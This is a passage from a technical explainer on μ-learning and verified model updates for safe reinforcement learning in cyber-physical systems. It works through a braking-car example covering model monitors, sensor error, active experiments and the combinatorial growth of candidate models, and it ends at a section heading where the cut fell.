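For this to work, the start state must satisfy the initial condition of every candidate, since nobody knows which one is accurate. Suppose the car starts 15 metres from the obstacle at 10 m/s. It has room to stop if B is 10 or 5, but if B is 2.5 it needs 20 metres. All three controllers permit braking, so the agent brakes and every test passes. If B is really 2.5, the algorithm identifies the weak brakes after one second, but the car still hits the obstacle at 5 m/s. To prevent this, the car has to start more slowly or further away. Deleting the 2.5 candidate would not help, because it may be the accurate one.

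This second induction doesn't assume that any candidate is accurate. As long as at least one candidate is consistent with every observation so far, the car is safe at the latest sensor reading, even if all the candidates are wrong about what will happen next. Guaranteeing safety at the *next* reading does require an accurate candidate, because without one, the transition that rules out the last remaining candidate could itself be a collision.

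### The set must contain an accurate model

The true braking rate must match one of the candidates, not just lie between them. If the brakes deliver 4 m/s², one second of braking leaves the car at 6 m/s after 8 metres. None of the three candidates predicts that, so the algorithm drops them all.

Fulton and Platzer acknowledge that a model with a continuous parameter needs further treatment, and suggest either choosing a limited number of values or adding a procedure that identifies the parameter from data. Feng and colleagues list finite families of models among the approaches that are limited in how they can express uncertainty.

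An engineer can also give each candidate a range of braking rates. One might cover 2.5 to 5 m/s² and another 5 to 10 m/s², with each proof using the lowest rate in its range. A speed reading of 6 m/s then rules out the stronger range and fits the weaker one. The car is safe, but at 10 m/s it has to keep the 39.8-metre gap required for a braking rate of 2.5 m/s², although 29 metres would be enough for its real brakes.

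Widening a candidate makes it more likely to be accurate but harder to contradict. Suppose the engineer adds a catch-all model that covers every braking rate from 2 to 12 m/s². It is accurate for any brakes in that range, so the theorem applies. But observations of those brakes will never contradict it, so its test always applies. At 10 m/s the car would need 47 metres before accelerating, however much it learned about its brakes. Candidates have to be narrow enough for observations to rule out the wrong ones, and the set still has to include an accurate one.

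An accurate model must also stay accurate. The environment in the definition is a fixed function of state and action, so the same model must always cover the same action in the same state. Brakes that fade as they heat up violate this if the state doesn't include their temperature. Suppose the brakes deliver 5 m/s² at first, and the algorithm drops B = 2.5. Later the car is travelling at 10 m/s with a gap of 25.5 metres, and it accelerates. If the brakes have faded to 2.5 m/s² by then, the car hits the obstacle at about 8.5 m/s. The algorithm was right to discard B = 2.5 based on the cold brakes, but that value became correct once they faded. An accurate candidate would have to describe the fading or allow for the weakest braking throughout.

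### There must always be a common safe action

Fulton and Platzer's definition requires that an action safe under every remaining model be available, so the theorem assumes this and doesn't prove it. Such an action may not exist even if each model has a safe action of its own. For example, a robot that must swerve left under one candidate model and right under another has no action that is safe under both.

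The car meets the condition because all three controllers permit full braking without any test. Braking therefore passes every controller monitor in every state, so line 5 never returns an empty set. In the stop-sign example of Fulton and colleagues, braking is also always allowed, and acceleration is allowed only when there is enough room.

For less obvious cases, an engineer can look for a shared fallback before the machine runs. In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) define a fallback control for a single model as a program whose results all pass that model's controller monitor. They prove that if the invariant holds and the fallback replaces a rejected action before it takes effect, the invariant still holds after the motion that follows. With several candidate models, a shared fallback must meet this definition for all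 of them. If it does, availability holds in every state the agent can reach.

Permission to use a shared fallback doesn't replace the initial conditions, because the fallback keeps the agent safe only from states in which the accurate model's invariant holds. In the example that starts 15 metres from the obstacle, braking was always available but didn't prevent the crash.

If no common action exists, `choose` receives an empty set, and the listing doesn't handle that case. In Fulton and Platzer's earlier definition for one model, the sequences end when the agent has no permitted action. The theorem still holds, because it covers only the states in the sequence. But a real car is still on the road when its controller has no permitted action, so the engineer has to rule this case out in advance.

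### The agent must observe the full state

μ-learning inherits the assumption Fulton and Platzer made for JSC, that the agent observes the full state directly. For the car, that means its position, its speed, the position of the obstacle and the time since the last decision.

The braking rate is also unknown, but μ-learning treats it as a constant that differs between candidate models, not as part of the state. The agent can infer it from changes in speed because it knows the speed. Mitsch and Platzer explain that when the speed is uncertain too, a monitor can draw only indirect conclusions about the quantities it can't measure, based on how the others change over time.

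A small measurement error can permanently rule out a model. If an exact model with B = 5 predicts a speed of 5 m/s, a reading of 5.1 m/s contradicts it, and the algorithm permanently drops it. A tolerance for sensor error prevents this, but too large a tolerance makes the candidates' predictions overlap. With errors of up to 1.5 m/s, a reading of 6.2 m/s after one second of braking fits both B = 5 and B = 2.5.

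Fulton and colleagues note that verified control usually assumes three things: the state of the world is available in symbolic form, the designer knows how every agent may decide, and the designer has an accurate model of motion. μ-learning relaxes the last two assumptions, because different candidate models can describe different drivers or brakes. It still assumes that the state is available in symbolic form.

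### What the guarantee covers

Theorem 1 applies from the first action, regardless of how much the agent has learned, what rewards it receives or how it chooses among the allowed actions. Even an agent trying to crash would stay safe if the assumptions held, because lines 4 and 5 determine the allowed actions before it chooses one.

The theorem is about the states the agent observes at its control steps. If the accurate model's equations also describe the motion between those steps, the original dL proof covers that motion as well.

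Fulton and Platzer say that the guarantee covers both the learning process and the final policy. But the policy has to keep running inside the loop, because a learned table of preferred actions may still list an unsafe action for a state the agent has rarely visited. The controller monitors prevent the agent from taking that action. If someone copies the policy to another car, the braking rates ruled out for the first car are possible again, so the new car must start with the full candidate set, from a state that satisfies every initial condition.

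The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will do its job well. For example, a car that brakes to a standstill and stays there satisfies the theorem. It also doesn't guarantee that the set of models not yet ruled out will shrink.

### What the caution costs

Fulton and Platzer call the rule in line 5 a "conjunctive constraint" and concede that it is often restrictive. For the car, the cost grows quickly with speed. These are the gaps, in metres, that it needs before accelerating:

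| Speed (m/s) | B = 10 | B = 5 | B = 2.5 (also the gap while all three survive) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 8.5 | 10.9 | 15.8 |
| 10 | 18.2 | 25.4 | 39.8 |
| 20 | 45.2 | 69.4 | 117.8 |
| 30 | 82.2 | 133.4 | 235.8 |

Until it has ruled out the model with the weakest brakes, a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) whose brakes deliver 10 m/s² has to keep almost three times the gap it needs. In traffic, other drivers would keep moving into a gap of that size.

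The candidate models in this example can be ordered from strong brakes to weak ones, and only the weakest one not yet ruled out determines what the car may do. Ruling out B = 10 allows no new actions while B = 2.5 remains, and the car stays exactly as cautious as it would be with a single worst-case model. Separate candidates help because observations can rule out the worst case. When candidates differ in kind, as with an obstacle that might move either left or right, the combined rule can be stricter than the rule for any one candidate.

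Adding candidate models makes it more likely that one of them is accurate. But each addition can only shrink the set of allowed actions in a given state, and may leave no action that every candidate allows. This matters because, as Krasowski and colleagues note, action masking needs a sufficiently large set of provably safe actions to work in practice.

The restriction also affects what the agent learns. Until the algorithm rules out B = 2.5, the agent never accelerates when travelling at 10 m/s with 30 metres of road ahead, so it gains no experience with that action. Once the action becomes available, the agent has to estimate its value from scratch. Its older estimates may also be inaccurate, because it formed them when fewer actions were allowed in later steps.

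How long the agent must stay this cautious depends on what it does. Accelerating from 10 m/s takes the car to 12 m/s in one second under all three candidates, so it reveals nothing about the brakes. If the obstacle is 50 metres away, the car may accelerate once. It is then 39 metres from the obstacle at 12 m/s, where the B = 2.5 test requires 52.2 metres, so it has to brake and learns how strong its brakes are. With no obstacle in range, the safety rule never forces the car to brake, and it can drive for hours without ruling out any of the three candidates.

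## How observations rule out models, and how actions are chosen to do it

The models that μ-learning drops depend on what the model monitor counts as a contradiction and on whether the agent takes actions that could produce one.

### A transition can fit the model and still fail the monitor

Fulton and Platzer define a model monitor as one that must be correct when it returns true, but the definition doesn't limit how often it may return false. A monitor that always returned false would satisfy this definition, and μ-learning would then delete every candidate model after the first step.

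Real monitors are far better than that, but ModelPlex gives the same one-way guarantee. Mitsch and Platzer start from the formula that is true for exactly the transitions the model allows, and they accept as a monitor any arithmetic formula that implies it. The monitor is exact if the two formulas are equivalent. Otherwise it is conservative and also rejects some transitions the model allows. These false alarms can remove the accurate model.

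ModelPlex replaces the loop with a single round, which can make every candidate's monitor return false. Suppose a sensor reading goes missing, and each monitor compares two states that are two seconds apart. In between, the car braked from 10 to 5 m/s and then accelerated to 7 m/s. The model with B = 5 allows this as two rounds, but no single round leads from 10 to 7 m/s in that way, so the monitor for that model returns false. The monitors for the other candidates do too.

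Rounding is another cause. Mitsch and Platzer evaluate monitors with interval arithmetic, in which the computer stores a lower and an upper bound for each number. The test x ≤ m passes only if the upper bound of x is no greater than the lower bound of m. This precaution is sensible for an inequality, but an equation amounts to two inequalities, x ≤ m and m ≤ x, and both pass only if the two intervals are the same single number. A test such as v⁺ = v − Bt⁺ therefore fails with any rounding, even if B is exactly right.

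A third cause of wrong rejections affects models in which the braking rate may vary during a control cycle. To simplify such a model, ModelPlex can look for one constant rate that would explain the whole transition. Suppose a model allows any rate from 2.5 to 5 m/s², and a car travelling at 10 m/s brakes at 5 m/s² for half a second and then at 2.5 m/s² for another half second. The car slows to 6.25 m/s over 7.81 metres. The only constant rate that gives this speed is 3.75 m/s², but at that rate the car would have travelled 8.13 metres. Since no constant rate fits both the speed and the distance, the monitor rejects the transition even though the model allows it.

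None of this appears in the proof of Theorem 1. In the preprint, Fulton and Platzer write that the monitor's verdict "must be true because m∗ is the accurate model". Their Theorem 2, which says that the accurate model stays in the surviving set at every step, relies on the same inference. But the monitor's definition holds in only one direction, so the accuracy of a model's equations doesn't guarantee a true verdict from its monitor. Both theorems therefore depend on the monitor raising no false alarms, which ModelPlex doesn't guarantee.

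Theorem 1 would still hold if the monitor were too lenient, but the other guarantee of μ-learning, that every surviving model's invariant holds at the latest reading, requires a monitor that is never too lenient. An exact monitor meets both requirements. An engineer who can't get one could derive two tests, a lenient one for deleting models and a strict one for certifying the current state. Fulton and Platzer use a single monitor for both.

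An exact monitor is achievable for simple models. Mitsch and Platzer prove that an algorithm can always decide whether a proposed monitor is correct if the differential equations have polynomial solutions (as the car's do) and the program contains no inner loops. They define correctness as the one-way condition, but an engineer can also use the prover to decide whether the converse holds, by the same reduction to real arithmetic.

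### Allowing for measurement error

An exact monitor still compares the model with sensor readings, and these differ from the true values. In their work on partially observable systems, Mitsch and Platzer assume that every reading ŷ is within a known distance Δ of the true value y. They then change the test. The monitor no longer checks whether the model leads from one reading to the next. It checks whether *some* true value within Δ of the old reading could lead, under the model, to a true value within Δ of the new one:

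`∃y (|y − ŷ| ≤ Δ and ⟨ctrl; plant; measure⟩ (the new readings match))`

If the monitor is exact and the sensors respect the error bound, this test never deletes the accurate model, because the true values themselves are the explanation it looks for. The bound has to be a hard one, though, and Mitsch and Platzer leave outliers to a separate sensor-fusion system. (Feng and colleagues treat noise statistically instead.)

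Allowing for measurement error makes the test weaker. Suppose the test uses only the car's speed readings, and each can be off by up to Δ. After one second of braking, the model with rate B allows any measured drop in speed between B − 2Δ and B + 2Δ, since both readings contribute an error. The ranges for B = 5 and B = 2.5 don't overlap if 4Δ is less than 2.5, so the speedometer's error must be less than 0.625 m/s for the test to be guaranteed to distinguish the two models.

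Another weakness of checking each pair of readings separately is that each check estimates the true value afresh. The true speed that explains one transition may differ from the one that explains the next, so small discrepancies can add up without any check failing. Mitsch and Platzer prove that after n accepted steps, the true value may be up to 2Δ(n + 1) away from the model's prediction. In their example, an aircraft measures another aircraft's speed, which is constant in the model. The true speed is 0.5 and Δ is 0.1, so after ten steps the bound is 2.2, more than four times the true speed. They show a run in which the other aircraft's speed drifts at times 6 and 7, but the monitor detects the drift only at time 8, when a single step exceeds the tolerance.

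Their remedy is a rolling estimate, an interval for the true value that the monitor carries from one check to the next. It works for braking too. Let the speedometer be off by up to 1 m/s. The car brakes at a true 5 m/s² from 20 m/s, so its true speeds are 20, 15 and 10, and the readings happen to be 19.5, 15.2 and 10.9. Here is what the candidate B = 2.5 makes of them:

| Time (s) | Reading (m/s) | True speeds within 1 m/s of the reading | Speeds predicted from the previous reading alone | Speeds predicted from the rolling estimate | Rolling estimate after the reading |
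| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 19.5 | 18.5–20.5 | – | – | 18.5–20.5 |
| 1 | 15.2 | 14.2–16.2 | 16.0–18.0 | 16.0–18.0 | 16.0–16.2 |
| 2 | 10.9 | 9.9–11.9 | 11.7–13.7 | 13.5–13.7 | none |

With B = 2.5, both transitions pass the pairwise check, because the predicted range of 16.0–18.0 m/s overlaps the measured 14.2–16.2, and the predicted 11.7–13.7 overlaps the measured 9.9–11.9. The rolling estimate rules out B = 2.5 because no single history fits all the readings. The car must be doing at least 16 m/s at one second, so braking can't bring it below 13.5 m/s a second later, but the reading at that point allows at most 11.9 m/s. B = 5 passes with a final estimate of 9.9–10.5 m/s, which contains the true speed.

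The controller has to allow for the measurement error as well. Mitsch and Platzer require a proof that it keeps the invariant true for *every* possible true value within the error bound, while the monitor only checks whether *some* value explains the readings. If a car's speedometer reads 10 m/s with an error of up to 0.5 m/s, the controller has to plan for 10.5 m/s. With B = 5, the gap it needs before it can accelerate rises from 25.4 metres to at least 27.1.

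The condition above contains "there is some y", and a solver has to remove such phrases before the monitor can run on board, which also makes the monitor larger. For a robot that avoids collisions, this step expanded the monitor that accounts for sensor error from 513 operators to 10,980 and took about 19 minutes of computation in advance.

### Narrow and wide models

When the brakes deliver 4 m/s², the observed motion contradicts all three exact candidates, including B = 2.5. Ruling out B = 2.5 is odd, because that model underestimates the brakes and its controller would have kept the car safe. But a model monitor tests whether the motion matches the model's prediction, so it rejects the model whether the brakes are better or worse than predicted.

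Tolerance for noise doesn't solve this, and it can even keep the wrong candidate. With a speedometer error of 0.5 m/s, true speeds of 20 and 16 m/s may be measured as 20.4 and 15.6, a drop of 4.8 m/s. The monitor for B = 5 accepts drops between 4 and 6 m/s, and the one for B = 2.5 accepts drops between 1.5 and 3.5. The algorithm therefore deletes B = 2.5, which is harmless, and keeps B = 5, which overrates the brakes.

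An engineer can instead widen the model, replacing "B is 2.5" with "B is at least 2.5, and may vary from moment to moment". Braking at 4 m/s² then doesn't rule the model out, but the 39.8-metre gap still applies however well the car brakes, just as the catch-all model described earlier keeps its restriction.

Adding narrower candidates alongside a broad one doesn't loosen the limits on the agent. Suppose the set contains "at least 10", "at least 5" and "at least 2.5". Any observation that fits "at least 5" also fits "at least 2.5", so the weaker assumption remains whenever the stronger one does. The agent has to satisfy both controllers, and the stricter controller belongs to the weaker assumption. In general, if one candidate allows every motion that another allows, and its controller is at least as strict, the other candidate never affects what the agent may do.

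Candidate models are useful only if they exclude each other. One way to ensure this is to give each model a separate band of braking rates, such as 2.5 to 3.5, 3.5 to 5.5 and 5.5 to 10 m/s², and to use the lowest rate in the band for its proof. The table compares four sets of candidates after the car has braked once for one second, assuming perfect sensors. It lists the gap the car needs before it can accelerate from 10 m/s.

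| Candidate models | Survivors if the true rate is 4 | Gap (m) | Survivors if the true rate is 5 | Gap (m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| exactly 10, 5 or 2.5 | none | no guarantee | exactly 5 | 25.4 |
| bands 2.5–3.5, 3.5–5.5, 5.5–10 | 3.5–5.5 | 31.6 | 3.5–5.5 | 31.6 |
| at least 10, 5 or 2.5 | at least 2.5 | 39.8 | at least 5, at least 2.5 | 39.8 |
| at least 2.5 only | at least 2.5 | 39.8 | at least 2.5 | 39.8 |

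The bands cover every braking rate from 2.5 to 10 m/s², and with them the car loses about six metres compared with knowing that its rate is exactly 5 m/s². Narrower bands would reduce this loss further, but sensor error limits the reduction. With a speedometer error of 0.5 m/s, one second of braking determines the rate only to within ±1 m/s², so it can't reliably separate bands much narrower than that.

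Using bands also requires the braking rate to stay within one band. If the brakes deliver 3.6 m/s² one day and 3.4 m/s² the next, the first observation rules out the band from 2.5 to 3.5 and the second rules out the band from 3.5 to 5.5, so no candidate model remains. The "at least 2.5" model would have covered both days. But μ-learning checks each transition separately, and if the rate may change every cycle, the rate in one cycle is no evidence about the rate in the next.

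### Choosing actions for what they reveal

Only braking separates the car's candidate models, but a reward for arriving early discourages the agent from braking. The benefit of braking, a smaller gap, comes only later, so an agent learning by ordinary trial and error may take a long time to discover that braking briefly increases its total reward.

Fulton and Platzer therefore add a variant called active μ-learning. Besides exploiting the best-known action and exploring others, the agent can now choose to eliminate a model. Each candidate gets a prediction function, which computes the next state from the current state, an action and a duration. An elimination rate, er, between 0 and 1, determines how often the agent insists on an informative action. Fulton and Platzer describe these two inputs without printing the code, but the new version of line 6 could look like this:

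```
experiments := the actions in allowed for which at least two models
               in M predict different next states
with probability er, if experiments is not empty:
    action := choose(experiments)
otherwise:
    action := choose(allowed)
```

If two exact models predict different states for an action, at most one of them can be right, so observing the result removes at least one. For wide models, this is guaranteed only if the sets of predicted states don't overlap. The agent can pick such an action without knowing which model is accurate, and Theorem 1 still applies because the agent picks from `allowed`.

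The delay from an experiment can be small compared with its benefit. If the car is travelling at 30 m/s on an open road and its brakes actually deliver 10 m/s², braking fully for one second slows it to 20 m/s, and it needs five more seconds to get back to 30. Over those six seconds it covers 150 metres instead of 180, so it arrives one second later. But at 30 m/s, the gap it needs before accelerating falls from 235.8 metres to 82.2. With perfect sensors, braking for a fifth of a second would be enough to tell the three candidates apart, since they then predict speeds of 28, 29 and 29.5 m/s. With a speedometer error of 0.5 m/s, the car has to brake for a little over 0.8 seconds to be sure of distinguishing B = 5 from B = 2.5.

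The proof covers only the obstacle ahead. Full braking on an open motorway could cause a collision from behind, and an engineer who wants the proof to cover that risk has to include it in the safety condition.

### When the surviving set shrinks to the accurate model

Fulton and Platzer say that an action distinguishes a wrong model m from the accurate model m\* if taking it removes m from the set of candidates. Their Theorem 3 covers agents with a finite number of actions and has two conditions. The first is that whenever some action that is safe under all the models would remove a model, the set shrinks with probability er. The second is that every state has an action that is safe under all the models and distinguishes m from m\*. Under these conditions, the probability that the algorithm has removed m approaches 1 as the number of steps grows. If the second condition holds for every wrong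 model, the set shrinks to m\* alone with probability 1.

The argument is short. Let k be the number of wrong models at the start. As long as m survives, each step has a chance er of shrinking the set, and the set can shrink at most k times before only m\* is left. So m can still be there after n steps only if fewer than k of those n attempts succeeded. The probability of that is

`Σ (n choose j) · er^j · (1 − er)^(n−j),   for j = 0, …, k − 1`

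The sum in the preprint lacks the factor "n choose j", which counts the ways of placing j successes among n attempts. The theorem still holds, because that factor grows only like a power of n while (1 − er)^n shrinks exponentially, so both versions tend to 0. However, the printed version is too inaccurate for estimating how long the process takes. With two wrong models and er = 0.1, it gives a probability of about 14% after 20 steps, instead of the correct 39%.

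The condition about every state is harder to satisfy than it sounds, and even the simple car fails it. When the car is at a standstill, all three candidates predict that braking leaves it where it is, and they also agree about the effect of accelerating, so no single action distinguishes them. If the car has enough room, it can still distinguish them by accelerating and then braking. The condition is therefore not necessary for convergence, although it is sufficient.

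Safety requirements can also prevent an experiment. Suppose a car's braking strength is known but its engine strength is not. Only accelerating would show which candidate model is right, but near an obstacle the car is not allowed to accelerate, because doing so would be unsafe under the candidate with the strongest engine. It has to wait until the road is clearer. If an action with an uncertain effect is never safe under all the candidates, the agent never tries it, and the models that disagree about it all remain in the set.

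### An experiment that closes off a better one

One might expect that an agent which removes a model whenever it can will end up with the smallest possible set. It may not, which Fulton and Platzer call "perhaps surprising" in *Safe AI for CPS*. Their 2019 paper gives a counterexample in a footnote, with a single variable x and a clock t:

`x ≥ 0 and t = 0 → [((?t = 0; (x := 1 ∪ x := 0)); {x′ = F, t′ = 1})*] x ≥ 0`

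(The inner brackets show that the test applies to both choices.) The controller sets x to either 1 or 0. Nothing resets the clock, so once time has passed, the test t = 0 fails and the controller can't choose again. The rate at which x changes is 0 in the first candidate model, 5 in the second, and equal to x in the third. All three are safe because x never becomes negative.

| Candidate | x after time t, if the controller chose 0 | x after time t, if it chose 1 |
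| --- | --- | --- |
| x′ = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x′ = 5 | 5t | 1 + 5t |
| x′ = x | 0 | eᵗ |

Suppose the accurate model is x′ = 0. If the agent chooses 0, x stays at 0, which contradicts x′ = 5. This counts as a successful experiment because it reduces the set from three models to two. But x′ = x also predicts that x will stay at 0. The two remaining models make the same predictions about everything that can still happen, so no later observation will separate them.

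If the agent chooses 1, the three predictions all differ at every later time except t ≈ 2.66, when 1 + 5t and eᵗ are equal. A reading at any of these other times rules out the two inaccurate models.

This doesn't contradict Theorem 3, because the theorem requires a distinguishing action in every state, and no state has one after the agent chooses 0. The failure arises because an action counts as distinguishing if it rules out even one model. A simple improvement is to count how many pairs of surviving models an action would separate. Choosing 0 separates two pairs and choosing 1 separates all three, so an agent that maximised this count would choose correctly here. But it would still look only one step ahead, and an action that separates many pairs now can remove the only opportunity to separate the rest. To avoid this, the agent has to plan whole sequences of experiments, each of which must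 be safe under every model that might remain at that point.

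## Building verified candidate models, and two simulated driving tests

μ-learning needs a set of proved models that includes an accurate one. An engineer could write and prove each model separately, but the car's three candidates differ only in their braking rate, so the three proofs would be nearly identical. Fulton and Platzer instead generate candidates by changing a model that already has a proof. They call such a change a verification-preserving model update.

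### What an update takes and returns

KeYmaera X users can store a proof as a short script, called a tactic, which the prover can run again at any time. For the car, the script fits on one line:

`implyR(1); loop(o − p > v²/2B, 1); onAll(master)`

The command `implyR` takes the initial condition as an assumption. `loop` starts the induction with the given invariant, the only part of the proof that took any thought. It splits the proof into three branches, one for each property an invariant must have. `onAll(master)` runs the prover's automatic search on every branch.

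An update takes a dL formula and its tactic, and returns a changed formula and a new tactic that proves it. In Fulton and Platzer's approach, the differential equations are an assumption about how the world behaves, and the controller's tests follow from those equations and the safety condition. So an update typically changes the equations first, then derives new tests for the controller and adjusts the proof.

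KeYmaera X checks the new tactic like any other proof, so a bug in the update's code can make a proof fail but can't make the prover accept a false formula. Some other methods for modifying hybrid programs lack this protection. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) discusses earlier refactoring techniques, which re-prove only what a change affects, and whose results are safe only if every operation is implemented correctly. It derives those operations in an extension of dL called differential refinement logic, so that the logic's proof rules justify them. If every run of one program is also a run of another, which can be expressed in this logic, the first program inherits the second one's safety. This suits changes that remove behaviour, such as a stricter test before accelerating. Adding noise or making an obstacle move creates new behaviour, so the old proof isn't enough.

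A successful proof doesn't show that the new formula is useful. The formal definition of an update requires only that the new tactic prove the new formula, and doesn't restrict how the new formula relates to the old one. Suppose an update added p < o to the conditions under which the car's motion may continue. The modelled car could then never reach the obstacle, so the proof would succeed even for a controller that always accelerates. *A Usage-Aware Sequent Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic* (2023) calls such a proof vacuous, because safety follows from the constraints on the physics alone. Its method tracks how a proof uses each constraint and computes changes to the constraints that keep the proof valid.

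### Setting parameters and tightening bounds

The simplest update replaces a parameter with a number in both the model and the tactic. It produces the candidates for B = 10, 5 and 2.5 m/s² from one proof that keeps B as a symbol. Their invariants are o − p > v²/20, o − p > v²/10 and o − p > v²/5, respectively.

A more automated version finds the parameters itself and uses the initial conditions to restrict their values. Without that restriction, it could set B to −1. The initial condition B > 0 would then be false in every state, which would make the safety formula true without showing that any state is safe.

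Another update replaces worst-case bounds with approximations. Engineers often simplify a model by assuming the largest value a quantity could take, which is safe but makes the machine more cautious than it needs to be. Suppose a coasting car slows down in proportion to its speed, so that v′ = −cv. In time T it covers v(1 − e^(−cT))/c. To avoid the exponential, the modeller might assume that the car doesn't slow down at all. The update uses the first few terms of a series instead:

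| Estimate of the distance | Formula | Result for v = 10 m/s, c = 0.5 per second, T = 1 s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst case | vT | 10 m |
| Series, two terms | v(T − cT²/2) | 7.5 m |
| Series, three terms | v(T − cT²/2 + c²T³/6) | 7.92 m |
| Exact | v(1 − e^(−cT))/c | 7.87 m |

The three-term estimate is slightly above the exact distance, so a controller can rely on it. The two-term estimate is too short, so a controller using it might start braking too late. The update therefore adds a step to each branch of the proof to show that the approximation is not too short.

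With this update, the engineer should remove the original model from the candidate set. The original allows at least as much motion as the improved version, so its stricter controller would cancel the gain, as with the broad candidates discussed earlier.

### Adding a disturbance to the car

The disturbance update is for engines and brakes that don't respond exactly as commanded. The car with an unknown disturbance d, which Fulton and Platzer use in the example mentioned earlier, shows what has to change:

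| Part of the model | Original car | Car with a disturbance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equation for speed | v′ = a | v′ = a + d |
| Step before each stretch of motion | none | d := *; ?(d_min ≤ d ≤ d_max) |
| Condition on the brakes | B > 0 | B > d_max |
| Gap needed to accelerate | vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B | vT + (A + d_max)T²/2 + (v + (A + d_max)T)²/2(B − d_max) |
| Invariant | o − p > v²/2B | o − p > v²/2(B − d_max) |

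The new step sets d to any value within the limits, and the proof has to cover all of them. The controller's test assumes the worst value throughout. The engine may push harder than commanded for one cycle, and the brakes may be weaker than commanded afterwards.

In the script, the `loop` command gets the new invariant. To see why the proof still works, let S be the car's spare room, o − p − v²/2(B − d_max). While the car brakes, its position changes at rate v and its speed at rate −(B − d), so the spare room changes at the rate

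`S′ = −v + v(B − d)/(B − d_max) = v(d_max − d)/(B − d_max)`

This is never negative, because v ≥ 0 and d ≤ d_max < B. If the disturbance is at its worst, the spare room stays constant, as in the original model. Otherwise it grows. While the car accelerates, the distance it covers and the speed it reaches are both greatest when d = d_max, and the test already reserves enough room for that case.

If the disturbance is at most 1 m/s² in either direction, with A = 2, B = 5 and T = 1 as before, a car travelling at 10 m/s needs a gap of 32.6 metres before it can accelerate, up from 25.4. This larger required gap would have prevented the earlier crash, in which a car whose brakes delivered 4 m/s² accelerated with a gap of 25.5 metres. Under the new controller, that car has to brake, and it stops after 12.5 metres.

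The argument never uses the lower limit d_min. An engineer could therefore delete that limit so that the model also covers brakes much stronger than expected, without increasing the gap. The usage-aware calculus is meant to find unused assumptions like this one.

Adding the disturbed model to the candidate set alongside the original means the car needs 32.6 metres no matter how precisely its brakes behave, which is the usual drawback of a broad candidate.

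### Obstacles that might move

Some candidate models describe different kinds of obstacle. A robot's camera may detect an object without showing whether it is a post, a person walking in a straight line or a machine moving in circles. Fulton and Platzer include an update that takes a model with a still obstacle at (x, y) and makes the obstacle move in a circle.

The equations for circular motion around the origin are x′ = −y and y′ = x. They keep x² + y² constant, because its rate of change is 2x(−y) + 2yx = 0. The paper mistakenly prints y′ = −x, which would keep x² − y² constant instead and send an obstacle starting at (1, 0) away along a hyperbola. The slides for Fulton and Platzer's talk have the correct signs in a similar pair of equations. If the code contained the same error, the proof that x² + y² stays constant would fail, exposing the error.

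In the controller, the update replaces every test of the robot's distance from the obstacle with a test of its distance from the whole circle. The updated proof first shows that the obstacle stays on its circle, then uses that fact in the rest of the argument. The robot doesn't have to predict where on the circle the obstacle will be, but it can't use a lot of the space. If the obstacle circles 5 metres from the centre and the robot must stay at least 2 metres away from it, the robot can't enter the ring between 3 and 7 metres from the centre, even when the obstacle is on the far side, 11 metres away.

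### Learning equations from driving data

The last update in the library doesn't need an initial model. It takes recordings of earlier runs and a safety condition, and produces differential equations that fit the recordings, a controller, an initial condition and a tactic that proves the resulting safety formula.

Fulton and Platzer outline the procedure and leave the details to Fulton's 2018 doctoral thesis. The algorithm searches exhaustively through the possible equations, solves the ones that fit, and uses the solutions to compute which actions are safe. The tactic then splits the controller into its separate choices and solves the equations again for each one.

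Suppose a recording shows a braking car slowing from 20 to 15, 10 and 5 m/s at one-second intervals. The equation v′ = −5 fits these speeds, but resistance proportional to speed doesn't, because a car that slowed from 20 to 15 m/s that way would be at 11.25 m/s a second later rather than 10. The algorithm can use v′ = −5 to calculate the stopping distance, v²/10, and then the gap the car needs before accelerating.

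The method works only for some linear equations, those whose solutions can be expressed in real arithmetic. These include the equations for constant braking, whose solutions are polynomials, but not those for circular motion, whose solutions are sines and cosines. The circular-motion update instead relies on a proof that the obstacle stays on its circle, which doesn't require solving the equations.

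The proof can't show that the learned equations will be right for the next drive. For example, recordings made on dry roads will produce a model of driving on dry roads. μ-learning therefore has to test a learned model like any other candidate. If several equations fit the recordings, it makes sense to include a model for each. Fulton and Platzer add that engineers must be able to understand a learned model, because otherwise they can't tell what its guarantee covers. This is one reason Fulton and Platzer prefer differential equations to large state machines.

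### How far updates extend the guarantee

Updates weaken what an engineer has to get right in advance. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer replace the assumption that the accurate model m\* is already among the initial models. They assume only that some sequence of updates leads to it from one of those models, m₀:

`m* = vₙ(… v₁(v₀(m₀)) …)`

For example, suppose a robot's brakes deliver 4 m/s², its motors are slightly erratic and the obstacle in front of it moves in a circle. Nobody has written a model of this combination, but an engineer can derive one by applying three updates to a model with a symbolic braking rate and a stationary obstacle. The engineer only needs to foresee the ways reality might differ from the initial model.

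μ-learning can only check the monitors of models that someone has built, so the existence of such a sequence isn't enough. Fulton and Platzer suggest applying every available update to every available model "out to some finite horizon". The guarantee then covers accurate models within that horizon.

The number of models grows quickly. With one initial model and u updates, there are 1 + u + u² + … + uʰ sequences of at most h steps. Many of them may lead to the same model, since the order of two updates often makes no difference. For five updates, the counts are:

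| Maximum number of steps | Models if order matters | Models if order never matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 31 | 21 |
| 3 | 156 | 56 |
| 4 | 781 | 126 |
| 5 | 3,906 | 252 |

Five updates is a small number, because each value of a parameter counts as a separate update. Three parameters with ten values each give 1,000 combinations.

The proofs take most of the computing time. At one minute per proof, 3,906 models would take 65 hours, which may be acceptable before a car goes on sale but not while it is driving. Fulton and Platzer therefore recommend applying updates at design time, although they say that doing so at runtime is possible and sometimes makes sense. Feng and colleagues object that precomputing safe actions for every possible model makes methods that verify in advance even harder to scale. Running the monitors takes less computation, since 3,906 models and two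 actions would require at most 11,718 short checks per control cycle.

A more serious problem is that the agent can only take actions that every remaining model allows, including absurdly pessimistic models. Suppose an engineer applies the disturbance update repeatedly, allowing another 1 m/s² each time. At 10 m/s, the gap needed before accelerating rises from 25.4 metres to 32.6, 44.7, 68.8 and finally 141 metres. A fifth application would leave no guaranteed braking. Any observation that rules out the most pessimistic version also rules out the others, so a car with perfectly good brakes would always need 141 metres at that speed. Somebody has to decide which of the generated models to keep, and deleting too many could remove the accurate one.

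The engineer also has to check that the generated models share a safe action and have a suitable starting state, because the individual proofs don't establish either.

### Cruise control with an unknown factor

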